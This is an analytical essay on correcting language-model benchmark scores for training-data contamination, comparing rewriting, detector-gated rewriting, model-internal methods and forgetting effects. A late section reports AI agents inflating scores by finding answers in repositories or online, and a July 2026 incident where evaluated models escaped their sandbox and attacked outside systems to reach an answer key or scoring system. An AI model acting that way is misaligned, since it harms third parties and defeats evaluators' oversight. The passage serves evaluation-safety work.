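Scores did not fall more on problems that were longer or more heavily reworded. They fell slightly more on problems with longer solutions and proofs, so some of the rewrites were probably harder. The other correlations offer limited reassurance. In RePro, the language model must reuse none of the original phrasing, so there were few lightly reworded problems for comparison. Averaging across models also hides any feature that helps some and hurts others. Zhou and colleagues do not treat the falls as proof of contamination.

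They also read problems that models got right only after rewriting, and in their examples the new version was clearer. One original is worded "What value of x will give the maximum value for" a quadratic expression, and a model may report the maximum itself instead of $x$. The rewrite is worded to request the value of $x$ at which the expression "attains" its maximum. Another original is about the difference between where two people "agreed to meet" and where they "should actually meet". In the rewrite, these are the "originally planned" and the "correct" meeting point. The algebra is no easier in either rewrite. These are after-the-fact explanations for a few chosen problems, but they show how a rewrite can hide inflation as well as exaggerate it. If clearer wording adds 3 points and the loss of memorized answers takes away 3, the score stays the same.

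### What happens to rankings

If rewriting lowers every model's score by the same number of points, their order does not change. Otherwise, the gap between two models changes by the difference in the number of points each one loses, even if neither has seen the questions. For example, if two such models score 75% and 73%, and rewriting takes 5 points off the first and 1 off the second, the second moves ahead by 2 points.

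Faulty rewrites lower high scores more than low ones, even when they affect all models alike. If 10% of the new questions have no correct answer, a model that scored 90% loses about 9 points and one that scored 40% loses about 4. This alone would not reverse their order, but an evaluator who treats the drop as a measure of contamination would conclude that the better model was more contaminated. Phi-3-mini scored almost twice as high as Mistral on GSM8K, and its score fell more than three times as far under "All". Faulty questions could explain part of that larger drop.

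A change in ranking is hard to interpret for the same reason. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 1.7B was 1.5 points ahead of GPT-4o on the original MATH-500 questions but 4.8 points behind when scores were averaged over all wordings. Qwen may have memorised some of the originals, or small models may handle unfamiliar phrasing less well. The original lead was also well within the margin of error, since there were only 152 questions.

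Rankings may often hold even when scores fall. Faghih and colleagues cite a study by Lunardi and others in which paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered scores substantially but left the leaderboard in largely the same order. This is most likely when the models' scores are far apart. In these studies, the effect of a question's form varies enough between models to decide which ranks higher when their scores are within a point or two.

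### Measuring the form effect on control items

An evaluator can estimate the form effect for each model with control items, which are unpublished questions of the same kind. The evaluator rewrites these items by the same procedure and tests the model on both versions. Since the model has seen neither version, the fall in its score on the control items estimates $d$. Subtracting this from the fall on the benchmark, $p \cdot g \cdot r + d$, leaves $p \cdot g \cdot r$, the part that comes from lost memory.

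In their experiment with planted leaks, Zhu and colleagues report the contaminated Llama-2's score on the unseen items only for the original wording. If they had also rewritten those items three times, they could have shown how much of the 26.2-point fall on MMLU came from the form of the questions. The Llama-2 not trained on the leaked items was a weaker control, because training can change how a model responds to new wording.

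Each model needs its own estimate, and a precise estimate requires many control items. If rewriting changes 19% of a clean model's results, the margin of error is 6.0 points with 200 control items and 2.8 points with 900, the number of new problems Opoku and Banahene have prepared for their larger audit. The error on the benchmark adds to this, so with all of GSM8K and 900 control items, the corrected fall would have a margin of about 3.7 points, more than the whole effect for Mistral.

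The control items also have to be about as hard as the benchmark items. RepliQA is certain to be clean, but if a model gets nearly every question wrong, its score can barely fall, so the form effect would look negligible.

An evaluator with hundreds of unpublished questions could also skip the rewriting and score models on the new questions directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. For a model that scores about 80%, this would be roughly as precise as estimating the form effect from the same number of items. But if the new questions were 3 points easier than the benchmark, the comparison with benchmark scores would be off by 3 points. Using them as control items would cause a much smaller error, because each one is compared with its own rewrite. Control items are therefore most useful when the evaluator can write new questions of the right kind but cannot be sure they match the benchmark's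 difficulty exactly.

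## Is the result an upper bound on the correction?

Treating every item as leaked corrects the score at least as much as rewriting only the items that a detector flags, provided the rewrites are not easier than the originals. The result is an upper bound only in this narrow sense. It does not bound the true inflation or the amount that a different method could remove.

Zhu and colleagues make the claim in two forms. After the experiment with planted leaks, they write that "All" illustrates the upper limit of "our rewriting setting". After testing Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, they call "All" a reference for the upper limit of "inference-decontamination", which would cover any method that corrects a score while the model is answering.

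### The scores in symbols

The narrow claim follows from counting. The symbols are the same as before: clean accuracy $A$, leaked share $p$, inflation $g$ on a leaked item, the share $r$ of it that rewriting removes, form effect $d$, detection rate $t$ and false alarm rate $f$. The leak adds $g$ points on a share $p$ of the items, so the original score is

$$S_{\text{original}} = A + pg.$$

If the evaluator rewrites everything, leaked items keep the rest of their inflation, $(1-r)g$, and every item loses $d$ points:

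$$S_{\text{all}} = A + p(1-r)g - d.$$

A detector splits the benchmark into four groups.

| Group | Share of the benchmark | Score with a detector | Score if everything is rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, flagged | $pt$ | $A + (1-r)g - d$ | $A + (1-r)g - d$ |
| Leaked, missed | $p(1-t)$ | $A + g$ | $A + (1-r)g - d$ |
| Clean, flagged | $(1-p)f$ | $A - d$ | $A - d$ |
| Clean, passed | $(1-p)(1-f)$ | $A$ | $A - d$ |

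The two strategies give different scores only on the items that the detector leaves alone, so the difference between them is

$$S_{\text{gated}} - S_{\text{all}} = p(1-t)(rg + d) + (1-p)(1-f)\,d.$$

If rewriting lowers scores on both leaked and clean items, then $rg + d$ and $d$ are both positive, so no detector can produce a lower score than treating every item as leaked.

In the benchmark from the first section, 40% of the items are leaked, the clean accuracy is 50%, the inflation is 40 points, and the detector has $t$ = 80% and $f$ = 30%. The original score is 66%. If rewriting removes half of the inflation and makes each item 2 points harder, rewriting only the flagged items lowers the score to 58.6%, and rewriting everything lowers it to 56%. Of the 2.6 points between these two scores, 0.84 come from clean items that the detector correctly left unflagged. A perfect detector would give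 57.2%, so 1.2 of the 10 points that the treat-all strategy removes come from making clean items harder.

### When the bound fails

If the rewrites are easier than the originals, $d$ is negative and the second term pulls the other way. The detector then gives the lower score whenever

$$-d > rg \cdot \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The fraction is the leaked share of the items that the detector passed, which is 16% in the example, so the bound fails once the rewrites are more than 3.2 points easier. If they are 4 points easier, the treat-all score is 62% and the detector's is 61.6%. On a benchmark with no leaked items, the fraction is zero, so the bound fails if the rewrites are easier at all, provided the detector passes some items.

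Rewrites are sometimes easier than the original items. The untrained Llama-2 gained 0.7 points on ITD's GSM8K rewrites, and some models in the paraphrase tests by Faghih and others gained about 3 points. Scores can rise more if the rewrites themselves have leaked. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which models trained on a paraphrased test scored 9.1 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, after correcting for how a clean model handles the two versions. Using those paraphrases as the rewrites would have raised the models' scores.

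The same analysis shows that an upper bound can be valid but useless. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, clean base models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Rewriting every item would have lowered their scores by about 21 points when no correction was needed.

The formula also assumes that the detector's mistakes are random within the leaked items and within the clean items. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 clean items correctly, and rewriting turns 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. Rewriting everything leaves the score at 50%. A detector that flagged exactly the 50 items with right answers would lower it to 42%, because those items can only get worse. No real detector is that selective, but MinKProb flags text to which the model assigns high probability, and the model may well answer more of those questions correctly. A detector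 could then produce a larger correction than "All" even if the rewrites are as hard as the originals.

In ITD the number of rewrites also differs, since "All" always makes three and a detector run often stops after one, so $r$ and $d$ may differ between the two. The bound then also requires that the extra rewrites don't raise scores. They didn't in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy kept falling over successive rewrites before levelling off, and "All" gave the lower score in all six comparisons.

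### The correction and the inflation are different quantities

The inflation of the whole score is $pg$, and the treat-all strategy takes off $prg + d$. The correction exceeds the inflation by

$$(prg + d) - pg = d - p(1-r)g,$$

which can be positive or negative. In the example, the correction is 10 points and the inflation is 16. For a model that never saw the benchmark, the inflation is zero and the correction is $d$.

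Rewriting every item ("All") does not give an upper bound on inflation. With leaks planted in Llama-2, this rewriting removed 11.3 of the 21.5 points of inflation on GSM8K and 26.2 of 33.9 on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's 30.9% on GSM8K after detector-gated rewriting as a return to normal, although it scored 18.6% on unseen problems. If scores stop falling after repeated rewriting, more rewriting of the same kind would remove little more, but the remaining score could still be inflated.

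An evaluator needs both $d$ and $r$ to calculate the inflation from the correction. Control items can provide $d$. Measuring $r$ is harder because it requires a model whose leaks are known, and the most careful attempt so far suggests that $r$ is small.

### How much of a leak survives rewording?

In September 2026, Opoku and Banahene reported planting leaks in four small models from different families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They started from 200 GSM8K problems, each with two paraphrases that changed the names, setting and sentence structure but kept the numbers, reasoning and answer. ITD rewrites GSM8K problems in a similar way. They leaked the original wording of 100 randomly chosen problems by mixing them into 1,000 training records and training each model on the mix for three passes. No paraphrase appeared in the training data. They trained each model four times with different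 random seeds.

Fine-tuning changes a model's general ability, so they used the other 100 problems as a baseline:

$$\text{effect of the leak} = (\text{change on leaked problems}) - (\text{change on the other problems}).$$

In the first Qwen run, for instance, accuracy fell by 9 points on the untouched problems and rose by 15 on the leaked ones, an effect of 24 points. The effect was calculated separately for the original wording and for the paraphrases. Each wording therefore has its own baseline, so a lower score on paraphrases that are merely harder is not mistaken for inflation removed by rewriting.

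| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Difference, which rewriting can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, an estimated 76% of the gain remained after rewording, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. So $r$ is about 24%, and could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 50%. If a whole benchmark had leaked to models like these, rewriting every item would remove about 6 points of inflation and leave about 19.

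The interval is wide because the estimate is one noisy number divided by another. More training runs would not narrow it much, since every run uses the same 200 problems. Opoku and Banahene write that a "substantial share" survives, rather than "most", because the interval's lower limit is just under one half.

A small correction can be misleading. StableLM gained 18 points on the leaked problems but slightly more on the paraphrases, so comparing the two wordings does not reveal the leak. The difference was negative in three of the four runs. Even for Qwen, a standard audit of all 200 problems would have missed the leak. In the first run, the leak moved the audit's estimate by 3.3 points, but the audit could not have reliably detected an effect smaller than 5.7 points.

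The effects also varied widely, and they don't all measure the same thing. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the untouched problems, so much of its 46-point gain reflects the lack of a similar decline on the leaked ones. SmolLM2 learned so little from the leak that its gain on paraphrases could be zero. Across the four runs of a single model, the gain on paraphrases varied by up to 16 points.

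ITD's "All" setting removed 53% of the inflation on GSM8K, about twice the 24% estimated here. It rewrites three times, and it was tested on different models and leaks. The 53% also includes any effect of $d$, so faulty rewrites may account for part of the fall in scores.

### A memorised answer option

Rewording a multiple-choice question can miss the leak entirely if the answer options stay the same. Opoku and Banahene tested this with StableLM on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They took the model's answer to be the option whose text it rated the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options.

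Their first attempt to plant a leak failed because the training records ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A", and the scoring method did not use letters. The model learned to favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. Their plan, fixed in advance, ruled out another ARC experiment after a failure. They ran one anyway because the fault was in the format of the leak, and they reported the change of plan.

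In the second attempt, each record contained the question followed by the text of the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 on versions with a reworded question and the original options, so rewording removed none of the gain. The model answered all 100 leaked questions correctly. It also answered 98 of the 100 reworded versions correctly, because the answer text it had memorised was still among the options.

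Rewording the options as well made a large difference. On those versions, the leak raised scores by about 20 points on average across four training runs, with a range of 18 to 24. A control run with the same training but no leak showed effects of 2 points or less, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the gains. Opoku and Banahene do not calculate a surviving share for ARC, because the model had reached 100% on the leaked questions and could not have gained more there.

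This may help explain why the MMLU results disagree so sharply. ITD rewords the options, and "All" removed 77% of the inflation in Llama-2. Chai and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed almost none of it in newer models. They kept the correct answers unchanged but do not say whether the options kept their exact wording. If the wording stayed the same, the models could have recognised the answers even when the questions were paraphrased.

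All of these leaks were deliberate and concentrated, and the models were far smaller than those whose scores matter most. Opoku and Banahene conclude that a leak's effect can carry over to new wording, but they do not claim to know how much of it does in practice. The ARC result comes from one model, and only a language model had checked the versions with reworded options. Larger models might generalise better from a leaked item, in which case rewording would remove even less of the gain, but this experiment cannot test that.

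### Methods that change the model instead of the question

If most of an item's inflation can remain after the question is rewritten, a method that intervenes on the model instead might remove more. Chai and colleagues compared five methods in 2026. ITD rewrites questions, and TED samples many answers and discards those closest to the model's most probable one. The other three need access to the model's internals.

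The first of them comes from Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (a separate team from the one behind ITD). A neuron here is one of the many numerical values that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. They fine-tune one copy of a base model with leaked items and another without, give both the same questions, and look for neurons whose values differ most. They then test candidate neurons by overwriting them with the values from the original base model. If $a$ is a model's accuracy before this replacement and $a'$ its accuracy afterwards, a set of neurons gets the score

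$$C = (a_{\text{contaminated}} - a'_{\text{contaminated}}) + 1 - (a_{\text{clean}} - a'_{\text{clean}}).$$

The score is high if the replacement lowers the contaminated copy's performance but not the clean copy's. The search finds about 5,000 "shortcut neurons". To evaluate a new model from the same family, the evaluator also runs the base model and copies these neurons' values from it into the new model before each token.

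Chai and colleagues borrowed the second technique, which they call Short Circuit, from research on memorization rather than decontamination. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) investigated which parts of a model let it recite its training text. In an attention layer, each position in the text normally takes in a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions. They replaced the table of weights with an identity matrix, so each position receives only its own information. Doing this in one of the last layers of GPT-Neo-1.3B sharply reduced verbatim recitation with little loss on ordinary benchmarks, whereas early layers mattered more for general ability.

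In DeconIEP, their own method, a small network $G$ takes the word vectors $e(x)$ of a question $x$ and produces the disturbance

$$\delta(x) = \zeta \cdot \tanh(G(e(x))),$$

which the evaluator adds to $e(x)$. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no number changes by more than the budget $\zeta$, which they set at 0.001. The reference model that guides the training of $G$ is usually the base model before fine-tuning.

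The approach is motivated by a mathematical bound. If $K$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the corrected model's output probabilities are from those of a truly clean model, then the two models' scores differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 would guarantee a score within 10 points of the clean one. However, an evaluator cannot compute $K$ for a real model because the clean model isn't available. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the trained network will reach a small divergence.

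The table shows accuracy on the leaked items when each item appeared three times in training. The third row gives the contaminated model's score on paraphrases of the same items, with no other correction.

| Accuracy (%) | Mistral, TruthfulQA | Mistral, MMLU | Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, MMLU | Llama 3, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 28.7 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 47.4 | 57.6 |
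| Contaminated copy | 97.6 | 89.2 | 97.6 | 90.5 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| Contaminated copy, on paraphrases | 97.1 | 87.5 | 95.2 | 87.2 | 98.1 | 90.1 |
| ITD | 97.6 | 88.6 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 | 88.6 |
| TED | 53.5 | 22.4 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 96.6 | 86.4 |
| Shortcut neurons | 66.8 | 38.0 | 68.4 | 41.6 | 81.8 | 69.0 |
| Short Circuit | 93.3 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 80.7 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
| DeconIEP | 53.3 | 45.8 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 53.6 | 74.1 |

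For Mistral on TruthfulQA, ITD left the score at 97.6%, while DeconIEP lowered it to 53.3%. This result would refute the broad form of the upper-limit claim if ITD had rewritten every item, but it probably didn't. The appendix says ITD rewrites "potentially contaminated prompts", which implies that a detector selects them, and Mistral's unchanged scores suggest that the detector flagged few or no TruthfulQA items.

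The paraphrase row better indicates what rewriting every item would have achieved, at least with one light rewrite. In all six columns, the paraphrases lowered the contaminated model's score by 0.5 to 3.3 points, while DeconIEP lowered it by 12 to 45. ITD's three rewrites might have done better than a single paraphrase, particularly if they reworded the options. But the result would depend on how thoroughly the evaluator rewrites, so it would still not be an upper limit for inference-time methods in general.

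DeconIEP came closest to the clean score in five of the six columns. It did less well in other settings. For example, when each item appeared five times in training, it left Qwen2.5 at 79.0% on TruthfulQA, 23.5 points above the clean score. Chai and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than to tune the others, and they trained its generator on other items from the same benchmark. They report that the reference model need not be perfectly clean, because results were largely stable when up to 30% of the test items had leaked to it.

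### Corrections that go too far

A correction can lower a score too far. On MMLU, TED lowered the contaminated Mistral's score to about half its clean score. With five repetitions in training, TED lowered it to 7.4% on MMLU and 8.6% on TruthfulQA, where the clean score was 28.7%.

Dong and colleagues tested TED on programming and arithmetic, where an answer unlike the memorised one can still be correct. A multiple-choice question has only one correct option, so if the model has memorised that option, TED discards it even if the model could also have worked it out.

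Replacing shortcut neurons can overcorrect for a different reason, since the model also uses those neurons for ordinary tasks. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on leaked MMLU items to 41.6%, compared with a clean score of 67.0%. On MMLU items that had never leaked, the score was 37.1%, compared with 67.3% for the clean copy.

Both this method and DeconIEP make a model more like its base model, so they may also undo legitimate learning. Zhu, Tu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K's official training problems, which does not leak the test. Its test score rose from 40.0% to 49.6%, and replacing the neurons lowered it to 45.3%. They regard the lost points as an unfair advantage from knowing the benchmark's format. But the training also raised Mistral's accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems from 31.8% to 42.8%, so it had probably learned some mathematics as well.

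Chai and colleagues compare methods by residual contamination, the absolute difference between the corrected score and the clean one. This measure doesn't distinguish these overshoots from corrections that are too small. TED's result for Mistral on MMLU is 22.7 points too low and ITD's for Qwen2.5 is 22.8 points too high, but the two look almost equally good on this measure.

The size of DeconIEP's correction also depends on the budget $\zeta$ that the evaluator chooses. For Llama 3 on MMLU, raising $\zeta$ from 0.001 to 0.003 cut the remaining error from 16.5 points to 3.4 but increased the loss on clean items from 4.1 points to 7.0. Raising it further to 0.01 barely reduced the remaining error and increased the loss to 10.2. An evaluator with no clean copy for comparison cannot tell when to stop raising the budget. In principle, decontamination can remove the whole score, since an intervention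 that makes every answer wrong also removes all of the inflation. A useful limit has to refer to the clean accuracy, which the treat-all strategy does not measure.

### What rewriting cannot reach

Some inflation does not depend on an item's wording. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination by what reaches the model: the item itself, the source material behind it, the outcome of the event it asks about, the general pattern of a benchmark's items, and an answer the model obtains during the test. ITD addresses the first kind.

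Even private benchmark questions can be leaked through their source material. If someone writes unpublished genetics questions from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can recall which gene is linked to which disease. Forecasting questions have a similar problem when the training data include the outcome. A model asked to predict which gene will turn out to cause a disease can simply recall the discovery. Rewording either kind of question doesn't prevent this, because the model can still recall the fact that answers it.

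In the experiments by Chai and colleagues, training Mistral on part of TruthfulQA raised its score on other TruthfulQA items, absent from the training data, from 26.9% to 86.1%. ITD left that score unchanged. The model may have learned a pattern shared by the correct answers, but the experiment does not identify it. The score equations above assume that leaks do not affect scores on clean items. Where they do, the total inflation is larger than $pg$, and the treat-all correction may fall even further short of it.

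Changing the numbers, names and irrelevant details in a question can expose some of a model's reliance on learned patterns. ITD keeps a GSM8K problem's numbers and steps, so a model that has learned the pattern of a calculation can still apply it.

The last kind arises when the model is an agent that can use tools. A software benchmark may leave the corrected code in the project's version history, where the agent can find it. An agent with web access may find the benchmark and its answers online. Rewording the items may not prevent this, because the fix stays in the repository and a reworded question may still contain enough distinctive terms for a search to find the benchmark. The score can therefore be inflated even if $p$, the share of items that leaked into the training data, is zero.

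In July 2026, models under evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts of the purpose differ. The operator first disclosed that the breach had reached an answer key, while outside investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring system. The wording of the questions was irrelevant in both accounts.

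Evaluators have to deal with this kind of inflation in each run. They can block network access, delete answers from the environment, read the transcripts, and monitor the boundary separately in case the agent alters its own records. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model obeys it.

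## When is it better than using a detector?

Rewriting every item gives a more accurate score than rewriting only the flagged ones once enough of the benchmark has leaked. Based on the MMLU results that Zhu and colleagues obtained with Llama-2, the threshold is about 10% of the items, or about 24% if their rewrites were harder than their check suggested. Both figures assume that the leak raises scores a lot. If the model has since forgotten most of what it memorised, the threshold can approach 100%, and the detector is then the better choice on almost any benchmark.

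### The break-even rule

Both strategies aim at the clean accuracy $A$. By the score equations, rewriting everything misses it by

$$E_{\text{all}} = p(1-r)g - d.$$

The first term is the inflation that survives rewriting, and $d$ is what the new wording takes off. A positive error means that the score is still too high. The detector-gated score lies above the treat-all score by

$$G = p(1-t)(rg+d) + (1-p)(1-f)d,$$

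so its error is $E_{\text{all}} + G$.

While the treat-all score is still too high, there is nothing to decide, because the gated score is higher still. The detector can only win once rewriting everything has pushed the score below $A$. The two errors are equal when $A$ lies exactly halfway between the two scores, so the treat-all strategy has the smaller error when $2E_{\text{all}} + G > 0$, which is to say when

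$$2p(1-r)g + p(1-t)(rg+d) + (1-p)(1-f)d > 2d.$$

Solving for the leaked share gives the break-even point

$$p^* = \frac{(1+f)\,d}{2(1-r)g + (1-t)(rg+d) - (1-f)d}.$$

If the denominator is negative or $p^*$ is above 1, the detector is better whatever share of the items leaked. If $d$ is zero, rewriting everything cannot overcorrect, and it is better whenever the detector misses items that rewriting would have corrected.

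The rule assumes that rewrites are not easier than the originals. If they are easier, both scores are too high, and the lower one is more accurate. The untrained Llama-2 gained 0.7 points on the GSM8K rewrites. With that gain, the treat-all score is lower once about 14% of the problems have leaked.

### The MMLU figures

In the experiment with planted leaks, the inflation $g$ was 33.9 points, and rewriting every item lowered the score on leaked items by 26.2 points. Llama-2 that had not been trained on the leaks lost 1.7 points on rewritten items. If we take that loss as $d$ and subtract it from 26.2, we get 24.5 points for $rg$, the memorised gain that rewriting removed. MinKProb flagged 79.4% of the leaked items and 29.8% of the unseen ones. The table applies these values to benchmarks with different leaked shares. We calculated its figures from Zhu and colleagues' results, and their paper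 does not give a break-even point.

| Leaked share | Error with no correction | Error with the detector | Error with everything rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| 5% | +1.7 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| 10% | +3.4 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| 20% | +6.8 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| 50% | +17.0 | +6.3 | +3.0 |
| 100% | +33.9 | +13.1 | +7.7 |

Treating every item as leaked is better than using a detector when more than 9.6% of the items are leaked. Below about 1%, leaving the benchmark alone is better than either correction. Above about 18%, the treat-all score is still too high, so overcorrection is no longer a risk.

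The form effect, $d$, is the most important input and one of the least certain, because the check on the untrained model used only 850 items and could have missed an effect of 5 points. If $d$ is 5 and the total fall on leaked items is still 26.2, then $rg$ is 21.2 and the break-even point rises to about 24%. Perhaps only the three successive rewrites under "All" have an effect that large, and the detector run's lighter rewriting lowers scores by 1.7 points. In that case, using the fall that Zhu and colleagues observed in the detector run, the break-even point is about 18%.

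The reference group may also be contaminated. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 had already seen part of MMLU before they planted anything, because MinKProb flagged nearly 30% of the unseen MMLU items but only about 1% of the unseen GSM8K problems. If they are right, some of the false alarms were correct detections, the 53.6% on unseen items was inflated, and part of the 1.7-point loss came from losing memorized answers. The break-even point would then be lower than 10%. The detection rate barely affects it. The paper's text gives 82.1% in one place instead of 79.4%, and using that figure changes the break-even point by less than half a percentage point.

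An evaluator rarely knows $p$, so the size of each possible mistake matters as well as the threshold. When $d$ is 1.7, rewriting everything on a clean benchmark adds 1.2 points of error compared with using the detector, while relying on the detector when everything has leaked adds 5.4. When $d$ is 5, the same mistakes add 3.5 and 5.4 points. Someone with no idea how much has leaked therefore has some reason to rewrite everything, but little if the rewrites are poor.

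The treat-all strategy can also have the smaller error for a bad reason. Suppose that rewriting removes only 24% of the inflation, as Opoku and Banahene estimated for GSM8K, and the other MMLU values stay the same. The break-even point drops to about 4%, so rewriting everything gives the smaller error over a wider range of leak rates. But with half the benchmark leaked, the treat-all score would be 11.2 points too high and the gated score 12.8, so neither is much use. Even if rewriting removed no memorised gain, the treat-all score would have the smaller error above a 3% leak rate, because harder wording happens to offset some of the inflation. The rule compares only errors in the average score, so damaging the questions can make the treat-all strategy look better.

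### Do large training runs forget leaked items?

The inflation in these calculations comes from a model that Zhu and colleagues tested right after training it on the leaked items. Developers often train a model on trillions of tokens after a benchmark question first appears in its training data, and that later training can erase the inflation.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times each, and held back 10,000 other questions for comparison. They measured training length in "Chinchillas", where one Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount a scaling rule of that name recommends. At one Chinchilla, inserting just four copies of each question raised the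 accuracy of a 774-million-parameter model from 49.2% to 64.8%.

Leaked questions had less effect when training was longer. For the smallest model, twelve copies of each question spread through the run added 18 points at two Chinchillas but had no measurable effect at fifteen. To test whether forgetting was the cause, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only between the first and second Chinchilla, then continued on clean data. After one more Chinchilla, every level of repetition still raised accuracy, but after five more, even 144 copies had no significant effect.

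They also leaked benchmark items four times to a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. OLMo-7B's full run used about 17.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and by their count most recent models of that size used at least 10 times the optimal amount.

Applying different amounts of inflation to the MMLU example shows how much this matters. The first row uses the original value, the second uses OLMo-7B's gain before the extra training, and the last uses what remains of 33.9 points after an 87% reduction. The other inputs are unchanged, except that the right-hand column assumes forgetting has also left the detector no better than chance.

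| Inflation on a leaked item | Break-even leaked share | Break-even share if the detector is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 33.9 points | 10% | 6% |
| 17 points | 20% | 12% |
| 10 points | 36% | 21% |
| 4.4 points | 98% | 47% |

If a model has forgotten most of a leak, rewriting everything is mostly a way of adding errors.

It is less clear how far this applies to current models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same benchmark questions and again found forgetting. However, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. The effect was also significant for the smallest number of copies but not for the intermediate numbers, which the researchers attributed to differences between the groups of questions. Larger models also memorise more. When Bordt and colleagues trained models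 on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Bordt and colleagues extend their result to larger models by calculation. Their optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks all the model's parameters slightly at every step, so the contribution of an early update fades as training goes on. In their experiments, forgetting was faster than this shrinkage alone would predict. They infer from the published training settings that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the data from the beginning of its training.

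That is little evidence about a leak near the end of training, or about a popular benchmark that recurs throughout it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come last, and those are the stages in which Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of ZebraLogic puzzles and Wang and colleagues planted leaks that raised scores by up to 11.8 points. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for examples that recurred throughout training, stronger even than for examples concentrated at the end. So a few copies in an early web crawl probably have little effect on a heavily trained model, and an evaluator who suspects only that should assume a small $g$. For a leak in the fine-tuning data, the evaluator should assume a value closer to those from the experiments with planted leaks.

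### Closed models and suspected cheating

Without token probabilities, an evaluator cannot run MinKProb, and the practical choice is often between rewriting everything and correcting nothing. Rewriting everything has the smaller error when

$$p > \frac{d}{(2-r)g}.$$

With the MMLU values, the threshold is about 4%, or 11% if $d$ is 5. Both are lower than the thresholds for beating the detector because the alternative is worse.

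The sampling audit by Opoku and Banahene can show whether the full job is worthwhile, since it needs only a right or wrong mark for each version of a question. After correcting the result with control items, they widen the interval by a margin $\rho$ in case the controls and the benchmark respond differently to rewording. If the intervals for the benchmark and the controls are $[L_B, U_B]$ and $[L_C, U_C]$, the interval for the part due to exposure is

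$$[\,L_B - U_C - \rho,\;\; U_B - L_C + \rho\,].$$

Five open models tested on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge showed no advantage that pointed to exposure, but the test could have missed one. The upper end of the interval for the advantage was about 5 points or less in only four of the ten model-benchmark combinations, and it reached as high as 21 in the others. The rule for declaring a leak would have caught a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. An evaluator who finds nothing this way has therefore not shown that the leaked share is below the threshold.

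If the evaluator suspects that a developer deliberately trained on the test, $p$ may be close to 1 and $g$ large, so the rule clearly favours rewriting everything. However, in the planted MMLU leak, which is such a case, the treat-all score was still 7.7 points above the score on unseen items. A developer who expects this check can also train on rewrites produced in the same way. A detector may still flag such a model, so it is more useful here as evidence about the developer than for choosing items to rewrite. The evaluator needs new questions to get a reliable score.

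### Comparing models on one cached test

When the purpose is to rank models, the case for treating every item as leaked is stronger than the break-even rule implies, provided all the models answer the same rewrites, because an error common to all of them leaves their order unchanged. Under detector-gated rewriting, a clean model scores $A - fd$, and the false-alarm rate $f$ varies between models. Suppose that MinKProb's GSM8K flags for Phi-3-mini (52.8% of the problems) and Mistral-7B (0.1%) were all false alarms, that the two models were equally able, and that rewriting a problem lowered accuracy on it by 5 points. Phi-3-mini would score 2.6 points lower than Mistral-7B solely because of the detector. If both models instead answered the same cached rewrites of every problem, each would lose 5 points and they would tie.

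The argument requires $d$ to be about the same for both models, which is not always true. The shared rewrites also leave a heavily contaminated model with an unfair lead. If one model saw the whole benchmark and another saw none of it, rewriting every item in the MMLU example would reduce the spurious gap from 33.9 points to 9.4, and no choice between the cached versions would change the remaining 9.4 points.

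Someone who only wants to know how the models rank could reasonably use the original scores without the correction. According to the title of Xiao and Cheng's 2026 analysis, contamination "inflates scores but rarely reorders" leaderboards.

### A fresh benchmark

On a benchmark published after a model's training data were collected, few items can have leaked directly, and the original score is probably best. If $d$ is 5 and nothing has leaked, rewriting every item lowers a correct score by 5 points.

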